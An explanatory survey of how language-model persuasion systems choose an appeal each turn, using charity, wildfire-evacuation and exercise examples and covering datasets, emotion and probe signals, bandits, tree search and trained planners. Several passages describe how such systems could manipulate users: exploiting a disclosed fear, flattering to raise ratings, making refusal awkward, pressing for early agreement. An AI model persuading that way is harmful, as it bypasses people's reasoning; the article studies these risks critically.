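# How language models choose a persuasion strategy on each turn, and the risk of manipulation

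## What choosing a persuasion strategy on each turn means

A persuasive dialogue system is a computer program that talks with a person to change what that person thinks or does. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists charity appeals, psychological counselling, price negotiation, debate and product recommendation among the uses of such systems. Recent systems run on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some also contain a selector, which picks a persuasion strategy after each message from the user. A persuasion strategy is a named way of trying to change someone's mind, such as giving evidence or telling a personal story. The language model then writes its reply using that strategy. A turn consists of one user message and the system's reply,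 so the selector chooses a strategy once per turn.

Suppose a chatbot asks people to give part of a small payment to a children's charity. A user asks, "How do I know any of this reaches a child?" The chatbot replies, and the user then raises a different concern, "Fine, but I lost my job last month and I'm scared of running short."

A fixed script has its lines in order before the conversation starts. Suppose the second line is a story about a girl in a refugee camp and the third is a figure for how many meals a dollar buys. A user who asks for proof gets the story, and when the same user then becomes frightened about money, they get the meal figure. Either line might have worked at another moment. An adaptive system would answer the doubt with the charity's published accounts. It would answer the worry by saying that a few cents is plenty, that giving nothing is fine too, and that any gift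 comes out of today's payment, not savings.

A plain language model with no selector would probably also adapt its reply sensibly to each of the two messages, since it has learned from many examples of people answering each other. A selector makes the choice of strategy a separate, named decision, which designers can log and reward during training, and assessors can inspect.

### The main kinds of appeal

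Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*. A logical appeal uses facts, evidence and argument. An emotional appeal arouses or addresses a feeling, such as sympathy, fear, hope or guilt. A credibility appeal tries to earn trust by pointing to credentials or a good record. The three go back to Aristotle, who held that a speech persuades through its argument (*logos*), the listener's emotional state (*pathos*) or the speaker's character (*ethos*), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* (2002) explains.

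The categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Wang and colleagues classify a sentence like the one sending the doubtful user to the charity's accounts as a credibility appeal, because it is meant to build trust in the organisation, though it also looks like an appeal to fact. One of their examples of a logical appeal is "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today", which many readers would call emotional. Their definition of an emotional appeal covers only eliciting emotions (through stories, empathy, anger or guilt), so calming a worried user might not count as one.

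Language models also disagree about which strategy a turn uses. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, had three models label the same 10,600 persuader turns, choosing from 41 strategies and nine other labels for things like greetings. All three chose the same label for only 34.1% of turns, and they disagreed most on fine distinctions, such as between rational and credibility appeals. Anyone comparing how often two systems "use emotion" should first check that both sets of labels use the same definition.

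### The loop

A system that chooses its strategy on each turn goes through four steps and then starts again:

1. Read the reaction. The system takes the user's latest message, usually with some of the conversation before it, and works out how the last reply went down.
2. Choose a strategy. The selector picks the appeal, question or other move for the next reply.
3. Write the instruction. The system turns that choice into text in the model's prompt, unseen by the user, about how to write the reply.
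4. Generate the reply. The language model writes it, the user responds, and the response is the input to the first step.

Chen and colleagues give the general form in their survey. The selector computes a strategy $s = f(h)$ from the conversation so far, $h$. The model then draws its reply from $P(\text{reply} \mid h, s)$, the probability distribution over replies given the conversation and the strategy.

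*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plays a fire-service operator who telephones residents as a wildfire approaches and tries to get them to leave. One resident, Bob, is a man in his twenties who is working from home and does not want to be interrupted. The system converts Bob's recent messages into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. A selector scores each of several operator styles against that embedding and picks the highest-scoring one. The system adds a description of that style and sample exchanges from earlier dialogues to the prompt, and the language model writes the operator's next line. Bob answers, and the process repeats. In the first simulated trials, each conversation lasted at most 15 turns.

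An assessor will not always find a separate component that selects the strategy. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (Nozue, Nakano and colleagues, 2026) uses a single prompt that contains the whole conversation, a list of strategies, and instructions to interpret the conversation, then infer a suitable strategy, then write the reply. The model still makes the same decisions, but in a single call.

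### Five terms from machine learning

The *system prompt* is text that whoever runs a language model places before the conversation. The model processes it along with the user's messages, but the user normally doesn't see it. The instruction from the third step can go in the system prompt or in another hidden part of the prompt.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do next based on what has happened so far. In the wildfire system, the policy maps the resident's recent messages to an operator style. In other systems, the policy is the language model itself, and it chooses the full wording of the reply.

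The *reward* is the number a learning system is trained to maximize. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 on the last turn of a dialogue in which the resident agreed to evacuate, and to 0 on every other turn.

*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for adjusting a policy so that it collects more reward. These methods count reward over the whole conversation, so a question that gains nothing now can still score well if it tends to lead to a yes five turns later. The wildfire selector learned this way from stored dialogues, some successful and some not. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) argues that a final yes or no does not separate skill from luck, and proposes a reward after every turn, equal to the change in what the other party believes.

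That other party is generally a *simulated user*, a language model playing the person to be persuaded, because real people are slow and expensive to test with and researchers don't want to practise wildfire calls on them. But results from simulated users can be misleading. In the first simulated trials of Zhang and colleagues, the adaptive selector won over 17 of 27 residents, while a plain language model without strategies won over 22 of 27. With human volunteers playing the residents, the selector won over 44 of 54 and the plain model 42 of 54. A gap of two conversations is weak evidence about which system is better, but the human results do suggest that the simulation had given the wrong impression of the selector.

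*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual fault with simulated users is that they give in too easily. It proposes training the simulated user as well, and rewarding it for resisting when that is reasonable.

### The PersuasionForGood corpus

Most of the charity examples in this field trace back to PersuasionForGood, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It contains 1,017 typed dialogues between pairs of paid online workers, who were randomly assigned to be persuader or persuadee. The persuader had to talk the persuadee into giving part of the task payment to Save the Children, and could use a sheet of tips on persuasion strategies. The persuadee knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten turns each, both privately entered the amount they wanted to give. Of the persuadees, 545 (54%) gave something.

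Four research assistants then labelled 300 of the dialogues sentence by sentence. They settled on ten persuader strategies: seven appeals and three inquiries, which are questions that prepare for an appeal. The examples below are sentences or parts of sentences from the corpus, and the counts cover the 300 labelled dialogues.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
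| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence | "A donation could help these children greatly." | 325 |
| Emotional appeal | Elicits a particular emotion | "This should make you mad and want to help." | 237 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites credentials or the charity's record | "the charity is highly rated" | 779 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request, then asks for more | "even a small help is a lot" | 134 |
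| Self-modelling | Offers to donate first, as an example | "I will match your donation." | 150 |
| Personal story | Tells of someone's experience of giving or receiving | "I like to give a little money to charity each month." | 91 |
| Donation information | Explains how donating works | "Your donation will be directly deducted from your task payment." | 362 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" | 167 |
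| Task-related inquiry | Asks for opinions and expectations | "What do you think of the charity?" | 180 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the persuadee's own experience | "Have you donated to charity before?" | 151 |

Another 1,737 sentences, such as greetings, thanks and the donation request itself, contained no persuasion strategy. The persuadees' sentences had their own labels, including positive, neutral and negative reaction, agreement to donate and refusal. The corpus therefore records both the persuaders' moves and the responses to them, which is the data needed to train a selector.

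However, human persuaders sometimes use several strategies in one turn, and sometimes none. *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding* (Chen, Ghosal and colleagues, 2020) reprints a dialogue from the corpus in which the persuadee asks which countries the charity works in. The persuader answers with a credibility appeal, an emotional appeal about children in Syria and a logical appeal, in three consecutive sentences. Petrova and colleagues found four or five distinct strategies in a typical dialogue, and classed 44% of persuader turns as only conversation management. A selector that must name one persuasion strategy for every turn therefore simplifies what the human persuaders did, and may apply more pressure than they did.

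Wang and colleagues first used the corpus to train a classifier to recognise the ten strategies, and it got about three sentences in four right. That use is now outdated, because a language model can both label the strategies and write the appeals, but researchers still use the corpus for testing. Nozue and colleagues extended its ten strategies to 31 and tried them on simulated donors, and Liu and colleagues used it in October 2026 as one of four benchmarks. The corpus also shows that scoring success by what a donor says in the chat can overstate it. Of 236 persuadees who agreed to donate during the labelled conversations, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised.

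### Adapting to a profile and adapting to a reaction

Wang and colleagues intended the corpus as groundwork for a system that adapts to its user, though in a different way from the opening example. Before the conversations, every participant filled in questionnaires on personality, moral outlook, values and decision style. The planned system would use a similar profile to choose its strategies, for instance by making more emotional appeals to extroverts, although the researchers warned against reading too much into that pattern.

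A profile exists before the first message and stays the same throughout. A system might learn from it that a user tends to be agreeable, but not that the user has just stopped doubting the charity and started worrying about rent. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction, describing what their system tracks as the user's current state, "not a static persona category". Some designs fall in between, such as the one in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026), which estimates the user's personality afresh on each turn from the latest exchanges.

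For an assessor, the difference matters first for consent. Wang and colleagues asked developers to tell people why they collect personal information and analyse psychological traits, and to obtain active consent. It is easy to see how this would work with a questionnaire, which a person can decline. A system that works from reactions doesn't need a questionnaire, because users supply the material by taking part.

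Choosing a strategy on each turn also raises the worry about manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. The user in the example mentioned a lost job and a fear. A system can follow the same four steps to address that fear or to exploit it, and a reward that counts only whether the user said yes doesn't distinguish between the two. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) compares such systems to a salesperson who puts away the brochure and starts a conversation to win trust and find out what is holding the customer back. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a static post with an AI agent, which can change its arguments from turn to turn to fit whatever the user has revealed. A reviewer can read a fixed script in full before anyone sees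 it, but can't do the same with an adaptive system's replies because they depend on what each user says.

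## Reading how the user reacted

Suppose the charity chatbot points the doubtful user to the charity's published accounts, and the user replies, "OK, good to know." The user may now trust the charity, or may just be being polite or want to end the conversation. The selector has to estimate which, so that the chatbot can address any remaining doubts, or simply explain how to donate if the user has already decided to give.

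Feedback is any user behaviour that the system treats as a sign of how the last turn went. The table lists the kinds of feedback from most indirect to most direct. An assessor should check the last column most closely, because training that rewards a signal favours every way of raising it, including ways that don't change the user's opinion.

| Signal | When it arrives | Why it is noisy | How a system could raise it without changing a mind |
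|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the reply | Every turn | Politeness looks like agreement, and a question can look like resistance | Ask things that anyone would say yes to |
| Inferred emotion | Every turn | Classifiers make many errors, and a sad reply may mean the appeal worked | Joke or pay compliments |
| Inferred mental state or personality | Every turn, from the text so far | A short chat contains little evidence of either | Draw out phrases that the estimator associates with openness |
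| Thumbs-up | After a reply, if the user bothers | Users may be rating the tone or the help they got | Flatter the user |
| Stated level of belief | Whenever the system asks | Repeated questions can change the answers | Make agreement the quickest way to stop the questions |
| Final act (donating, leaving, buying) | Once, at the end or later | One yes or no covers every turn, and money, time and luck affect it too | Preselect the donation or make refusing awkward |

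Direct signals come late or seldom. A donation is strong evidence, but it comes only once and doesn't show which of ten replies helped. A promise to donate comes sooner but is weaker evidence, because people often break it, as they did in PersuasionForGood. A thumbs-up is direct because the user chose to send it, but it measures whether the user liked the reply, and training on such ratings can teach a model to manipulate. So a system that adapts on every turn has to rely mostly on the signals in the top half of the table and guess the user's reaction from text.

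### Emotion as a running score

*Do You Know My Emotion?* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced CFO-Net, an early attempt to turn emotional reactions into a score for each strategy. The system was built and tested on PersuasionForGood, where it recognised which strategy a human persuader was using but didn't talk to anyone itself. It is now of historical interest, but its "feedback memory" is a simple version of what a selector needs.

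The idea came from counts in the corpus. When a persuadee reacted positively to a strategy, the persuader used it again later in 63% of cases. When the reaction was negative, the persuader dropped the strategy in 75% of cases. These figures describe the habits of human persuaders and don't show that repeating a well-received strategy brought in more donations.

CFO-Net gives every strategy a weight $\gamma$, which starts at 1. After each exchange, it estimates which strategy the persuader used and whether the persuadee's emotion was positive, neutral or negative. It then updates that strategy's weight:

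$$
\gamma \leftarrow \begin{cases} \gamma + \mu e^{-(1-y)} & \text{if positive} \\ \gamma & \text{if neutral} \\ \gamma - \mu e^{-(1-y)} & \text{if negative} \end{cases}
$$

Here $y$ is the classifier's confidence in the emotion, between 0 and 1, and $\mu$ sets the size of the step. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels the persuadee's response to a personal story as positive, with a confidence of 0.9. The story's weight rises from 1 to about 1.45. An equally confident negative reading would cut it to about 0.55. The network then combines the weighted strategies with the text of the conversation to predict the persuader's current strategy.

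Adding the memory and its associated parts raised the macro-F1 score for recognising strategies from 61.74 to 65.41. (Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over all categories, and 100 is perfect.) The emotion classifier scored only 63.91, so many of the readings used to set the weights are wrong. The formula does little to limit the effect of these errors. With three possible emotions, the classifier's confidence in the top one can be as low as a third, and the weight still moves about half as far as it would at full confidence.

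Even with better classifiers, a pleasant reaction wouldn't show that the user had been persuaded. Some emotional appeals in the corpus try to arouse anger or guilt. If one succeeds, the user's reply may well sound negative, and the strategy loses weight even though it worked. Friendly small talk is weighted more heavily because it gets pleasant replies, whether or not it persuades.

### Estimates from inside the model

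A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works towards the next word. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. If $h$ is the list of activations at some point in the conversation, the probe computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged.

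Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes to estimate whether the persuadee had been persuaded, which appeal the persuader was using (logical, emotional or credibility), and whether the persuadee was high or low on each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. They trained the probes on activations from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, using about 100 conversations per label written by GPT-4o. Running a probe after every turn gives a curve that shows where in the conversation persuasion was going well or badly.

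On DailyPersuasion, a set of conversations written by language models, the success probe was right for 95% of whole conversations and 91% of single turns. The single-turn figure is the better guide because most of these conversations end in success, so a probe with a strong bias towards calling turns successful can still score well on whole conversations. Another probe with that bias scored 97% on whole conversations but only 68% on single turns.

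The human conversations in PersuasionForGood were harder for the probe. It separated donors from non-donors best around turns 8, 10 and 12, when people usually said whether they would give, and did worse during the practical details and goodbyes that followed. In one failed conversation, the estimated chance of success fell sharply at "I just can't see doing that" and rose again at "Have a nice day!" In the machine-written conversations, the decision usually came in the last turn or two, so a probe tuned on them is likely to give too much weight to how a human conversation ends.

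Jaipersaud and colleagues had no reliable labels for strategies. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers instead measured how closely the probe's mix of strategies matched that of another model, GPT-4.1 Nano. On most turns, the probe matched it more closely than the answers they got by asking Llama directly. This shows that the probe and GPT-4.1 Nano agree, but they may both be wrong.

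The probes did slightly better than prompting on extraversion, but worse on conscientiousness and agreeableness. Estimated agreeableness dropped when one persuadee asked a clarifying question. A real trait doesn't change because of one question, so the probe was probably picking up the tone of the moment. Still, very low estimated agreeableness or very high estimated neuroticism in turns 3 to 5 flagged a large share of the conversations that ended in refusal, with few false alarms, though GPT-4.1 had written some of the failed conversations to balance the test. High agreeableness and low neuroticism were poor signs that someone would donate, so resistance seems easier to detect than agreement.

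The main advantage of probes is that they need less computation than prompting. To prompt a model for an estimate, a system has to run the model on the conversation again for each question. A probe needs one small calculation on activations that the model has already produced, and it saves more computation if the system wants an estimate for every turn or every word. The researchers' timings assume that those activations are available. An operator who runs the model has them, but companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally don't provide them. An operator who uses such a service would need to run a second, open model over the conversation, which reduces the saving.

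### Asking people after every message

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by asking people how much they agree. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, using a platform called PersuasionTrace. In the study, 255 people in the United States each completed one conversation in which GPT-5 tried to persuade them about one claim. They rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 at the start, after each message from GPT-5, and at the end. GPT-5 argued for the claim if the first rating was 50 or below, and against it otherwise.

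The 255 conversations were of several kinds:

- 84 people discussed "Social media are making people stupid" and also rated related beliefs.
- 106 discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job.
- 32 discussed a range of standard debating topics in text, and 24 did so by voice.
- 9 formed a control group, who rated one claim while chatting about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

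Conversations lasted four turns, except those about personal decisions, which lasted two to ten. People in the text, voice and personal-decision groups moved towards GPT-5's side significantly more than the control group did, although the control group had only nine people, which is a small baseline.

A clustering algorithm sorted the ratings of the 84 people who discussed social media into two patterns. In the first, 44 people barely moved, ending on average 4 percentage points closer to GPT-5's side. The other 40 ended 44 points closer. They shifted a lot early on, then moved part of the way back and settled.

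Surveying people only before and after would show an average shift of about 23 percentage points, which describes neither group. The individual answers could still reveal the split, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that overall movement largely drives the clusters. But a before-and-after survey can't show when beliefs changed, and the timing matters for a selector. A selector that scores each strategy by the change in belief straight after it would credit whatever came first and penalise whatever came later, even if the order of the strategies made no difference. The repeated questions may also have shaped the pattern, since people who have to give a number after every message may start sticking to it.

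The study provides much less evidence about which strategies moved whom. GPT-5.1 scored each of the persuader's messages from 0 to 2 for logical, emotional and credibility appeals. Among the 32 people who typed about standard topics, more credibility appeals were associated with less persuasion ($p = 0.048$), while logical and emotional appeals had no clear effect. The same negative association appeared in 750 earlier debates from another study ($p = 0.031$). Among the 84, more emotional appeals were associated with being in the group that moved a lot ($p = 0.043$), and credibility appeals made no clear difference.

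These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, and two of the three only just pass the usual 0.05 threshold. GPT-5 also chose its words in response to the person, so it may have talked up its credibility because they were already resisting. The scoring counted only attempts to build up the speaker's own credibility. The researchers' example is a message that cites what an emergency doctor told the speaker, which an AI would have to make up. The scoring didn't cover pointing a donor to a charity's audited accounts, so the result gives no reason to avoid doing that.

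A working system can't collect a number from the user after every message, so the researchers also built a simulated user that keeps one internally. It has a small network of linked beliefs, such as "short-form feeds reduce attention span" and "social media are making people stupid". A language model splits each message into separate claims. A claim that favours a belief multiplies the odds of that belief by $1 + fu$, where $f$ is the claim's strength and relevance and $u$ is how clearly the claim points towards the persuader's side. With $f = 0.5$ and $u = 0.8$, a belief held at 50% rises to about 58%. A language model then writes the simulated user's reply to match the updated beliefs.

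An AI judge rated this simulated user's behaviour about as human-like as that of real participants (81 against 80 out of 100), while an ordinary language model playing the same part scored 65. The two simulated users predicted individual people's final beliefs almost equally well. They differed most clearly when a deliberately useless persuader only repeated that the claim was true, or false. In one case, this repetition raised the ordinary simulated user's belief from 3% to 92%, though GPT-5's real arguments had hardly changed it. Repetition ranked second out of six persuaders with the ordinary simulated user and last with the belief network. Stated beliefs, which are a fairly direct signal from a person, may be close to worthless when they come from a language model playing one.

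### Why silence is weak evidence

Most users won't report a number, so a system may treat a lack of objections as progress. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that suggest this is risky. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told them that their partner was either an AI chatbot or another person. In both cases a language model wrote the replies and was instructed to argue for the opposite view, so the only difference was what participants believed about their partner.

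People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, using fewer negations, fewer words like "but" and "however", and fewer statements defending their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone else's mind and see little point in trying with a machine whose position seems fixed. Arguing back makes people come up with reasons for their own view, so those who don't bother are easier to persuade. Three variations support this. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, and again when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. It also disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer.

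Stanford (2025) reports a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages with an AI label, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. If that holds for messages people can't reply to, it is hard to reconcile with Tomaino's last variation. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that the conversations worked whether or not people recognised the AI as AI, so the label doesn't always matter. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT corrected economic misconceptions less well after a short message described it as biased against the participant's side. A selector given only the weaker reaction might wrongly treat it as evidence against the chosen strategy.

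Tomaino's results show that some people who stop objecting to an AI are changing their minds. Others stay quiet because arguing seems pointless, and the selector can't distinguish the two groups. In a made-up example, half of users disagree at a given moment, and nobody who agrees objects. If 80% of those who disagree say so to a human partner, one in six silent users still disagrees. If only 50% say so to an AI, one in three does. A cautious designer would record silence as missing information and have the chatbot ask an open question, such as what still bothers the user about donating, before it moves on to the request.

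## Choosing the next appeal

After the system estimates how the user reacted, the selector picks the next strategy. For someone who still doubts the charity, it could offer evidence, tell a story or ask what would resolve their doubts. Designers have built selectors in five main ways: asking the language model to reason about the choice, learning from past results with a bandit algorithm, simulating how the conversation might continue, training a small separate planner, and training the language model itself to favour strategies that have worked. These methods differ in how much data they need, how long the user has to wait and how easily an assessor can see why the system chose a strategy.

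### Asking the model to reason

The simplest way to select a strategy is to prompt the model to choose one based on the user's apparent intent before it writes the reply.

In *Persuading across Diverse Domains*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained a model called PersuGPT to work this way, using a step they call intent-to-strategy reasoning. In their example, a persuader wants Mike to install a home security system, and Mike asks whether such systems are expensive and complicated. Before replying, PersuGPT writes a hidden note that Mike is showing interest and that the reply should explain the smart features and ease of use. It learned this from DailyPersuasion, a dataset of roughly 76,000 conversations that GPT-4 wrote with such notes included.

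Jin and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning step helps models other than PersuGPT. Human annotators rated how persuasive single replies looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the step, GPT-4's average rose from 4.01 to 4.17, while that of ChatGPT, a weaker model, fell from 3.91 to 3.83. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT reasoned too poorly to infer what users wanted. Both changes are small, and the ratings don't measure whether the replies persuaded anyone.

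Nozue and colleagues' agent, published in February 2026, uses the same approach with a longer list of strategies, drawn from social psychology, behavioural economics and communication theory. They tested it on 300 simulated donors, with GPT-4o playing both persuader and donor. The agent persuaded 55.3% of the donors with no list of strategies, 76.0% with the ten from PersuasionForGood, and 83.3% with its own list of 31, which included a description of each strategy.

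These figures suggest that a list helps, but there is less evidence that the model chose well from it. Two of the 31 strategies, emotional appeal and foot-in-the-door, made up nearly half of the agent's choices. The choices also depended heavily on how the prompt presented the list. With bare labels, the agent asked about the donor's own experience in 17% of its replies and never asked whether the donor knew the charity. When the researchers added descriptions, those two figures swapped, but the success rate hardly changed (from 83.0% to 83.3%). Since such a large change in the choices made almost no difference to the result, the choices probably weren't following the donors' needs very closely. Nozue and colleagues conclude that the agent didn't adapt its strategies properly to the context.

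In a newer design, *MA$^{2}$P* (2026), the system picks one high-level strategy at the start, which then guides its choice on each turn. This should make the choices more consistent, but if the initial strategy is a poor one, the system may keep following it.

The main advantage of all these systems is that they can start without any data on what works. They also write down a reason that an assessor can read, although it isn't always what produced the reply. The main drawback of a fixed prompt is that it doesn't change in response to results, so even if emotional appeals fail with a hundred doubters in a row, the model gets the same prompt for the next one.

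### Learning from results with a bandit

A bandit algorithm keeps count of which choices have worked. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. A contextual bandit also uses information about the situation, since the best machine may depend on it.

Suppose the charity chatbot has tried two appeals on two kinds of user, ten times each. Some users doubt that the money reaches children, and others worry about their own finances. The numbers are invented, and a success means the user agreed to give.

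| | Logical appeal | Emotional appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Doubters | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Worried users | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Everyone | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

A selector that ignores context can use only the bottom row, where both appeals score 9 in 20, so it will succeed about 45% of the time whichever it chooses. If it can distinguish the two groups, it can give evidence to the doubters and reassurance to the worried users. It will then succeed about 65% of the time, assuming the groups are equally common.

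That gain depends on classifying users correctly. If the system mistakes a third of the doubters for worried users and a third of the worried users for doubters, its success rate drops to about 52% and it loses two thirds of its advantage.

Ten tries are also not much evidence. A common way to allow for this is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and to update it with each result. After $s$ successes in $n$ tries, the estimate is a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate is, and its mean is

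$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

For doubters, the posterior means (the averages after updating) are $7/12 \approx 0.58$ for the logical appeal and $3/12 = 0.25$ for the emotional one. For worried users, they are $4/12 \approx 0.33$ and $8/12 \approx 0.67$. Each mean is slightly closer to one half than the raw success rate, and this gap shrinks as results accumulate.

If the system always chose the appeal with the higher mean early on, it might never retry an appeal that failed the first few times by chance. Thompson sampling avoids this by drawing one random value from each curve and using the appeal with the highest draw. With the numbers above, a doubter would get the logical appeal about 96% of the time and the emotional appeal about 4% of the time. As the counts grow, the curves narrow and the system uses the weaker appeal less often. By design, some people still get the appeal that currently looks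 worse, which is much harder to accept in a wildfire than when the system is asking for a few cents for charity.

Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Physical Activity and Tailored Behavior Change Messaging*, used Thompson sampling to choose a daily message encouraging people to walk more. There were four types of message: one asked people to track their own walking, one described the benefits of a walk, one described the harm of skipping it, and one said that others in the group were meeting their goals. The algorithm works as follows:

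1. Record the person's context $x$, which consists of their confidence about exercising, their openness to joining others, and whether they are more focused on making gains or avoiding losses.
2. Draw one set of coefficients, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, from the current posterior distribution.
3. Score each message type $a$ as $\mu_a = x^\top\beta + \gamma_a$.
4. Send the type with the highest score.
5. Ask the person how acceptable the message was, from 1 to 5, and use the answer as the reward.
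6. Update the posterior distribution and repeat.

In the third step, the context term $x^\top\beta$ is the same for all four types, so it cancels out when the algorithm compares them. Context can raise or lower all the scores together, but it can't change which one is highest. In the charity example, a model of this form would learn that worried users agree slightly more often than doubters (10 of 20 against 8 of 20) and that the two appeals are equally good. It would then choose appeals the same way for everyone, just like the selector that ignores context. For context to affect the choice, the formula needs separate coefficients for each type, $x^\top\beta_a$, which take more data to estimate.

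The latest version of the study reports 941 ratings from 54 people over 30 days. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of several ways of producing the message:

| Who chose the type | Who worded the message | Mean rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Fixed template | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

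Messages worded by a language model scored about a point higher than the templates, but some of that gain may reflect length, because the templates were much shorter. Letting the bandit choose the type of message made no clear difference with either kind of wording. Song and colleagues still see practical advantages in combining a bandit with a language model, because the prompt is shorter and the bandit's choices are easier to monitor. They also found little sign that people in different contexts preferred different types of message, so a corrected formula might not have helped much in this study.

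### Simulating replies before choosing

The bandit in the walking study treats each message as a separate decision. In a conversation, though, one turn can make a later one more effective. Tree search accounts for this by simulating several possible continuations before each reply, much as a chess program considers moves and countermoves.

The best-known early example is GDP-Zero, from Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*. It involves no training. The same language model proposes strategies, writes the persuader's lines, plays the user and estimates how well things are going. Before each real reply, the system repeats four steps:

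1. Selection. Starting from the current conversation, it follows the most promising strategies tried so far and simulates the exchange for each.
2. Expansion. When it reaches a point it hasn't explored, it asks the model several times which strategy should come next. The answers give a distribution over strategies.
3. Evaluation. It adds a request for a donation to the simulated conversation and asks the model several times how the user would respond. The answers give an estimated chance of success.
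4. Backpropagation. It updates the average score of every strategy on the path that led there.

When the simulations run out, the system picks the strategy it has tried most often and sends the best reply it drafted for it.

In the selection step, each strategy $a$ at point $s$ gets the score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average result so far, $N$ counts the tries and $c$ controls how much the search explores. Suppose $c$ is 1, and the search has tried a logical appeal four times with an average of 0.5 and an emotional appeal once with a result of 0.4. The logical appeal scores $0.5 + 2.24/5 \approx 0.95$ and the emotional appeal $0.4 + 2.24/2 \approx 1.52$. The search tries the emotional appeal next, despite its lower average, because it knows less about it.

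Yu and colleagues adapted the usual method to conversation by making each point in their tree stand for a sequence of strategies, such as a credibility appeal followed by a personal story, rather than exact wording. The system can write new lines each time it passes through a point, so one odd simulated reply doesn't distort everything that follows it.

The benefit of the search depended on the number of simulations and on a setting that controls exploration. ChatGPT judged GDP-Zero's planned replies against its own unplanned ones on 154 turns from PersuasionForGood. With 5 simulations, it chose the planned reply 50.65% of the time, about chance, and each reply took 18 seconds. With 50 simulations, the figure rose to 59.32%, but each reply took 740 seconds. With 10 simulations, adjusting the exploration setting raised the figure from 50.86% to 57.79%, and each reply took only 36 seconds.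 A larger adjustment gave 53.03%.

In a small test, 40 people used GDP-Zero and 35 used plain ChatGPT. The GDP-Zero users rated their system more convincing (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96) than the ChatGPT users rated theirs. The lower manipulation rating is encouraging, although people can't report manipulation they haven't noticed.

Models have become much faster since 2023, but a search still needs many model calls for every reply. Its results also depend on how accurately the model simulates the user. If the simulated user gives in to appeals to guilt more readily than a real one, the search will favour those appeals. Later designs have mostly moved the simulated conversations into training, where they don't delay replies.

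### Training a small planner

*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a planner called PPDPP. It uses RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than ChatGPT, to choose one strategy from a fixed list based on the conversation. An unmodified large language model then writes the reply.

The planner first learns to predict the strategies that human speakers used in labelled conversations. It then trains on simulated conversations, in which one copy of ChatGPT writes replies using the planner's chosen strategies and another writes the user's replies. After each exchange, the system prompts a third copy, the reward model, ten times with a multiple-choice question about whether the goal has been reached, and averages the results. If the goal has been reached, the conversation ends and the planner receives that average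 as its reward. Each earlier turn subtracts 0.1 from the total. Reinforcement learning then makes the choices that led to high totals more likely. The penalty for each turn discourages rambling, but it also encourages the planner to press for an early decision.

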